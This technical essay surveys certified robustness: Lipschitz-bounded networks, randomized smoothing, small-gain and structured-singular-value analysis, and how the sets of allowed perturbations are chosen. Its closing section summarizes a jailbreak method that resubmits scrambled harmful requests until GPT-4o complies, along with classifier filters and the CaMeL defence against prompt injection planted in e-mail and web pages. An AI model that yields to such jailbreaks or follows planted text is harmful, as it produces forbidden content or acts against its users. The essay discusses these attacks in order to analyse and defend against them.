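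ReLU units discard part of the signal even when the layers are orthogonal. If the product of the norms has to be 1, the two-unit formula for $|x|$ can only produce $|x|/2$, and halving a network's leads also halves its certified radii. Many designs therefore replace ReLU with units that preserve lengths, such as an absolute value or a unit that sorts its inputs. Another solution is to add the layer's input to its output, because $x-2\max(x,0)=-|x|$. The constant of this layer is 1, although adding the constants of its two terms gives a bound of 3.

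*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) builds networks that satisfy LipSDP's inequality by construction. Its sandwich layers place the activation between two matrices that a Cayley transform produces together. These layers can represent every network that satisfies the inequality for a chosen constant, including the two-unit network for $|x|$, which a limit on the product of norms excludes. This saves parameters; on CIFAR-100, a sandwich network with 3 million parameters performed about as well as an earlier design with 118 million.

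Convolutions, which apply the same small filter all over a picture, are harder to keep orthogonal. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove that a filter acting on one channel with wraparound at the edges preserves lengths only if it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the picture and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Each training step multiplies these matrices by something close to a small rotation, which takes little enough computation to train networks with one to two billion parameters.

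Transformers do not fit this scheme easily. The products in their attention layers, such as $x_1x_2$, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because the slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which can be arbitrarily large. Researchers have built modified attention layers with finite constants, but Brau's group knows of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

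### How much of the test set these networks certify

The table compares BRONet, a 2025 convolutional design, with LipNeXt. All radii are Euclidean, and neither network trained on additional pictures.

| Data and radius | BRONet: clean accuracy | BRONet: certified accuracy | LipNeXt: clean accuracy | LipNeXt: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
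| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 81.6% | 42.5% | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 54.3% | 40.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 41.2% | 29.0% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

A radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 brightness steps in one value, or of one step in each of 1,296 values. That is fewer than half the values in a CIFAR-10 picture, so the certificate does not cover a one-step change to all of them.

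Size explains part of the improvement, since the LipNeXt network for ImageNet has two billion parameters, compared with 86 million for BRONet. More training data also helps. With images from a generative model added to the CIFAR-10 training set, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7 percent clean accuracy and certified accuracy of 81.7 percent at radius 36/255 and 55.8 percent at 108/255. Without these images, larger LipNeXt networks gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy, so robust overfitting is not limited to adversarial training.

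Tests with attacks suggest that much more robustness is possible than has been certified for these networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps 87.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, while the best LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 55.8 percent at the smaller radius of 0.42. Since attacks overstate robustness and certificates understate it, the gap in true robustness may be smaller.

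Comparing the LipNeXt certificates with verifiers such as α,β-CROWN requires converting between norms, because the verifiers' usual CIFAR-10 radii, 2/255 and 8/255, are in the maximum norm. A Euclidean radius of 108/255 contains a maximum-norm ball of about 1.95/255, so the LipNeXt certificates nearly cover 2/255. Covering 8/255 would take a Euclidean radius of about 1.74, roughly four times as large. Certifying with a known Lipschitz constant is faster, since it takes one pass through the network to get a radius, while a verifier has to solve an optimization problem for each image.

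The strongest competitor in the Euclidean norm is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ in every pixel and the top two classes win shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the votes, the certified radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90 and 10 percent, it is 0.64. This is also a gain bound. The noise ensures that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original network's constant.

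Smoothing therefore works with any network, including transformers. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier, and certified 71 percent of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt certifies 41.2 percent at 0.14 and, with a separately trained network, 22.4 percent at 1. But smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes per picture, and it estimates the vote shares from a finite sample, so a certificate can be wrong. The usual limit on that risk is 0.1 percent, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses.

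Software errors can make deterministic certificates wrong too. Power iteration, a common way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the norm from below. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, starting from equal parts of both directions, the successive estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and just under 2. Stopping at the first would make the certified radius about 26 percent too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler and co-workers of a widely cited certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although the auditors found adversarial examples within that radius.

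### Networks with a loop

The small-gain theorem applies directly when a network sits inside a feedback loop. Suppose the submarine's autopilot includes a neural network that reads the depth error and adds its own correction, which is zero when the error is zero. With $K=1$ and an accurate model, the rest of the loop has a gain of 1 from disturbance to error, so the theorem guarantees stability for any network with a Lipschitz constant below 1. With $K=1.8$ that gain is 5, and the theorem requires a constant below 0.2. Fazlyab's group cites this kind of stability analysis as one reason to compute tight bounds on Lipschitz constants.

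Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, contain a loop of their own. The state $h_t$ after step $t$ feeds into the next:

$$h_{t+1}=\max(Wh_t+Ux_t,\,0).$$

If $W$ and $U$ have spectral norms of 0.8 and 1, a change in the state shrinks by at least a fifth at each step, and the gain from the whole input sequence to the whole state sequence is at most $1/(1-0.8)=5$. If the norm of $W$ is 1 or more, this argument does not bound the gain.

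An implicit network has a feedback loop but no time steps. Its output is the $h$ that solves $h=\max(Wh+Ux,0)$. If the norm of $W$ is below 1, there is exactly one solution, and repeatedly substituting $h$ into the right side converges to it. This condition is not necessary for uniqueness. A single unit with $W=-5$ and $U=1$ also has exactly one solution for each $x$. If two solutions for the same $x$ differed by $b$, the unit's inputs would differ by $a=-5b$. The rule $b(a-b)\ge0$ would then require $-6b^2\ge0$, so $b$ must be zero. The small-gain theorem cannot prove this because it does not use the sign of the feedback.

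The solution for $x=1$ is 1/6, but repeated substitution from zero alternates between 1 and 0. Moving only a fifth of the way to the new value at each step gives 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and converges. So a designer who relies on the weaker condition also needs a suitable solver. Brau's group describes simulating analogue audio circuits as a case where the stronger condition matters. The simulation repeatedly substitutes signals into learned models of the circuit's parts, and it is certain to converge if the combined map has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Layers built to limit their Lipschitz constants can guarantee that.

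### Learning as a loop

Training is itself a feedback loop, since each error changes the weights that make the next prediction. Control theorists computed the gain of this loop in 1993, twenty years before adversarial examples in deep networks became known. *H^∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation*, by Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath, studied least mean squares (LMS), a 1960 algorithm by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff. At each step the algorithm receives an input vector $x$ and a noisy target $x^\top w+v$, where $w$ holds the unknown true weights and $v$ is a disturbance. It subtracts its prediction $x^\top \hat w$ from the target, multiplies the difference by $\mu x$, and adds the result to its estimate $\hat w$.

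Let $u=w-\hat w$ be the error in the weights and $e=x^\top u$ the prediction error before the disturbance. The algorithm sees $e+v$, so the new weight error is $u'=u-\mu x(e+v)$. If $\mu\|x\|^2\le1$, then

$$\frac{\|u'\|^2}{\mu}=\frac{\|u\|^2}{\mu}-2e(e+v)+\mu\|x\|^2(e+v)^2\;\le\;\frac{\|u\|^2}{\mu}-e^2+v^2.$$

Adding this up over all steps, with $u_0$ as the initial weight error, gives

$$\sum_i e_i^2\;\le\;\frac{\|u_0\|^2}{\mu}+\sum_i v_i^2.$$

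The least-mean-squares (LMS) algorithm keeps the energy of its prediction errors no greater than the energy of the disturbances, counting the error in the initial guess as a disturbance. No algorithm can guarantee a lower ratio of error energy to disturbance energy, because the disturbances could make every target agree with the initial guess. With no observed error to correct, the algorithm would keep its initial weights, and each prediction error would be as large as the disturbance that cancelled it. LMS is therefore H-infinity optimal, although engineers had for decades regarded it as an approximation to least squares. Exact recursive least squares has no such guarantee, and in a simulation by Hassibi and colleagues its worst-case gain grew with the number of observations.

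Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients for training neural networks, applies the same kind of update to a nonlinear model. The guarantee then holds only locally, when the initial weights are close enough to the true ones and the disturbances are small. Far from the true weights, training may get stuck and the ratio may become arbitrarily large. In a follow-up, *H^∞ Optimal Training Algorithms and their Relation to Backpropagation*, Hassibi and Kailath derived algorithms with a global guarantee, but each update requires all previous weight estimates.

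The result best fits systems that learn from a stream of data they cannot store, such as noise cancellers, whereas a classifier trains on the same pictures many times. The gain also measures how errors in the targets affect errors in the predictions, not how changes in pixels affect scores. Szegedy's group found its adversarial examples in networks trained by backpropagation.

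## Why are worst-case designs often too cautious?

The small-gain theorem guarantees that a feedback loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is small enough. It uses only a limit on the size of the unknown part of the loop, but engineers usually know more than that. They may know that each of an aircraft's two actuators can be stronger or weaker than the model assumes, and that neither responds to commands meant for the other. This uncertainty is structured because it enters the system in known places. Uncertainty is unstructured when the engineer assumes only a limit on its size, so the analysis must allow for any signal affecting any other.

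### Two gains and a matrix

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the orders to the two actuators, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the errors in their responses. The unknown part of the loop turns orders into errors, $v=\Delta u$, and the known part turns errors into new orders, $u=Mv$. Suppose that at some frequency

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}\delta_1&0\\0&\delta_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

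The loop becomes unstable when a signal can sustain itself, which happens when $\det(I-M\Delta)=0$.

The first actuator turns a signal of 1 in the first order into an error of $\delta_1$, which adds $0.1\delta_1$ to the second order. The second actuator turns that into an error of $0.1\delta_1\delta_2$, which returns to the first order as $\delta_1\delta_2$. The signal sustains itself when $\delta_1\delta_2=1$, so at least one of $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must have a size of 1 or more.

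Now let Δ be any matrix. If the second actuator responds to the first command with a gain of only 0.1, a signal of 1 causes an error of 0.1, which $M$ multiplies by 10, so the signal returns to 1 after one trip around the loop.

| What the engineer allows to vary | Smallest change that destabilizes the loop |
|---|---|
| One gain at a time | None |
| Both gains, separately | 1 |
| Every entry of Δ | 0.1 |

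The first row follows because the returning signal is $\delta_1\delta_2$, which is zero whenever either gain is zero. If the entries in $M$ were 1,000 and 0.001, the last row would be 0.001 and the others would not change. Doyle warned in *Analysis of feedback systems with structured uncertainties* (1982) that ignoring the structure can make the answer arbitrarily conservative, and that testing one perturbation at a time can make it arbitrarily optimistic.

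His remedy was the structured singular value,

$$\mu(M)=\frac{1}{\min\{\|\Delta\|:\ \Delta\text{ has the given structure and }\det(I-M\Delta)=0\}},$$

with $\mu=0$ if no such Δ exists. Here $\|\Delta\|$ is the spectral norm, which for two separate gains is the size of the larger one. In the example μ is 1 for separate gains and 10 for unrestricted ones. Scherer credits Michael Safonov with the equivalent margin 1/μ.

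### A test that is exact for the wrong set

The small-gain test's answer of 0.1 is correct for the set the test covers. The loop is stable whenever $\|\Delta\|$ is below $1/\|M\|$, and at exactly $1/\|M\|$ some Δ always destabilizes it. That Δ turns the output that $M$ amplifies most back into the input that produced it, as the leak between the actuators did.

The condition is exact for one particular set of perturbations, and Doyle recalled in 1996 that this exactness prompted much of the later work on conservatism. For a different set, block-diagonal perturbations, a course chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare calls the same condition "far from necessary." Designs based on it are too cautious there because they allow for actuators responding to each other's orders. *The Complex Structured Singular Value* (Packard and Doyle, 1993) says engineers came to see unstructured uncertainty as too crude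 for many applications.

A change of units removes the caution in the example. Measure the first order and the first error in units ten times as large. Each gain $\delta_i$ compares two quantities in the same units, so it keeps its value, but both nonzero entries of $M$ become 1. The small-gain test now guarantees stability for any two gains below 1, which is the exact answer. In general,

$$\mu(M)\le\min_{D}\|DMD^{-1}\|,$$

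where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds one positive scale for each separate block of uncertainty. Finding the best scales is a convex problem, and a linear matrix inequality expresses it, as in robust optimization. Doyle proved that the bound equals μ when there are at most three separate blocks. For more blocks, Packard and Doyle report that early computations usually put it within a few percent of a lower bound.

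The units may differ from one frequency to the next. If the engineer uses the same units at every frequency, the bound is looser for components whose behaviour does not change over time. But Packard and Doyle cite results suggesting that the bound is then exact for a larger set, which also includes components that are nonlinear or vary with time.

### Why nobody computes μ exactly

The scaling bound is useful because computing μ is NP-hard. *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (Braatz, Young and colleagues, 1994) proved this for real gains, such as an unknown mass or stiffness. The proof starts from the problem of maximizing a quadratic function whose variables each lie between two limits, which is already NP-hard when the function is not concave. It then builds a loop in which the unknown gains represent the variables. A signal passes through the gains, then through the matrix of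 the quadratic function, then through the same gains again, and returns multiplied by the function's value. Deciding whether μ reaches a given level is then equivalent to deciding whether the function reaches a given value. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems* (Toker and Özbay, 1998) proved that computing μ is also NP-hard for complex gains, which represent components that may also delay a signal.

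A set can also be too narrow. In an example of Scherer's, a single real gain δ multiplies two signals, and

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&m\\-m&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $m=0$, a gain of 1 destabilizes the loop and μ is 1. If $m=0.001$, no real gain can destabilize it and μ drops to 0. Yet a gain of about 1 that also shifts the signal's phase by a thousandth of a radian would still destabilize the loop. Every physical component has such small shifts. Scherer warns that an engineer who computes μ at a finite list of frequencies can miss such a jump. According to Packard and Doyle, the jumps disappear, under mild assumptions, once the model also includes some complex uncertainty.

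### The ball of pixels

The maximum-norm ball used in adversarial training resembles the unrestricted Δ, since every pixel may change independently of its neighbours. The set of all matrices contains the diagonal ones, so an engineer who ignores structure gets a safe but overcautious design. The norm ball, however, leaves out most of the shifts, rotations and blurs that pictures undergo. Shifting a picture of thin black and white stripes by one pixel changes pixels by the full range of 1, about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255. A classifier can therefore give up accuracy to gain protection against noise that no camera produces, and still be vulnerable to a slight turn of the camera.

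If the ball is too large, it also contains changes that alter the right answer. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and co-workers modified handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, while staying within the radius for which a classifier was certified robust. The classifier's answer stayed the same, as the certificate guaranteed, but it was now wrong.

In 2021, Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi measured how well protection against one kind of change carries over to another. They also trained a network on a perceptual set, which contains every picture that the network itself represents internally in nearly the same way as the original. A similar distance, computed with another network, had agreed well with people's judgements of which changes they could see. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The warps move pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness.

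| Training | Unaltered | Maximum norm, 8/255 | Euclidean norm, 1 | Small warps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Small warps | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual set | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |

The perceptual network never trained on any of these three attacks. Compared with maximum-norm training, its accuracy is 18.8 points lower against maximum-norm attacks and 41.6 points higher against warps. That is good evidence that a better set protects against unseen attacks, although 30 percent accuracy is still low. The classifier also measures the distance, so any blind spots it has carry over to the set.

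In the same period, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter learned the uncertainty set from data. They trained a generator on pairs of pictures, such as one scene under two kinds of lighting. The generator takes a picture and a short list of numbers and returns a changed picture. The uncertainty set contains every picture the generator can return when the list stays within a norm ball. This is closer to structured uncertainty, because the ball limits a few meaningful directions instead of thousands of separate pixels. The resulting guarantees cover only changes that the generator can produce.

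### Training against several attacks at once

A designer who cannot pick one set might train against all of them, but Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved in 2019 that doing well against all of them at once can be impossible. The earlier constructed example, with one strong pixel that has the right value in 95 percent of pictures and 10,000 faint ones, shows why. One attacker can shift every faint pixel by up to 0.06, and another can change a single pixel by up to 2. After the many-pixel attack, a picture of a cat has a dog's faint pixels and, 95 percent of the time, a cat's strong pixel. The same is true of a picture of a dog after the single-pixel attack reverses its strong pixel. Whatever share of these cats a classifier gets right, it must therefore get at least that share of these dogs wrong. The same holds with cats and dogs exchanged, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most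 100 percent.

The tradeoff also appears in real data, though it is less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST against attacks in the maximum norm, the Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute changes. The networks reached only about 50 percent accuracy when the attacker could choose among the three, partly because training produced gradients that misled the search for attacks. In 2020 Pratyush Maini, Wong and Kolter combined the three norms inside every step of the attack instead of running three separate searches. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy against the strongest of the three attacks from 40.6 to 47.0 percent.

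### Does the ball describe any attacker?

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that most defence papers studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security problem. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it, and has no reason to keep each pixel's change within 8/255. An attacker also need not start from a particular image. If a filter misclassifies 1 percent of ordinary inputs, someone who submits 69 different ones has an even chance of getting at least one through without altering any of them.

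Nicholas Carlini and co-workers gave the fullest reply a year later, in advice on how to evaluate defences. They argued for studying adversarial examples not only to stop attackers, but also to learn how badly a system can fail in the worst case and to measure how far machine perception still is from human perception. On this view the norm ball is a minimum test, because a classifier that an invisible change can fool will also fail against any larger set that includes that change.

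The reply justifies using the ball to test classifiers, provided the radius is small enough to leave the right answer unchanged, but it does not justify calling a network secure because it passes. Gilmer's criticism therefore still applies to any paper that claims to protect a deployed system. The warp column shows that a good score in one norm can mean little for another kind of change.

### Sets of text

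Anyone defending a language model has to choose which set of attacks to defend against, since an attacker can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning. In a 2025 position paper, Javier Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and a co-author argued that attacks on these models are less clearly defined than the older problem of small pixel changes to images, and harder to defend against and evaluate. A program can check whether a picture lies within 8/255 of another, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement.

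Counting an attacker's attempts is one alternative to using a norm. In late 2024, John Hughes and colleagues took harmful requests, randomly scrambled letters and changed capitalization, and resubmitted each request up to 10,000 times. GPT-4o eventually complied with 89 percent of the requests. This method resembles Gilmer's attacker who keeps trying.

Anthropic defined its set by topic in its constitutional classifiers, published in early 2025. A written list describes permitted and forbidden content, and a language model turns it into training examples, then translates them and rewrites them in the style of known attacks. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. They raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation by 23.7 percent. A successor from January 2026 judges each answer together with the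 conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This set has no exact boundary, so the evidence that the filters work is how long human testers tried to get past them.

Software agents that read e-mail and web pages allow something closer to Doyle's structured uncertainty, because the designer knows where hostile text can enter. In CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and co-workers proposed in 2025, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second model reads the untrusted text but cannot take actions. Whatever the text contains, it cannot add a step to the program, and the system checks where each piece of data came from before using it in an action. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the revised paper reports that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected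 system. The guarantee covers only the agent's actions, so a planted sentence can still distort a summary the user asked for.
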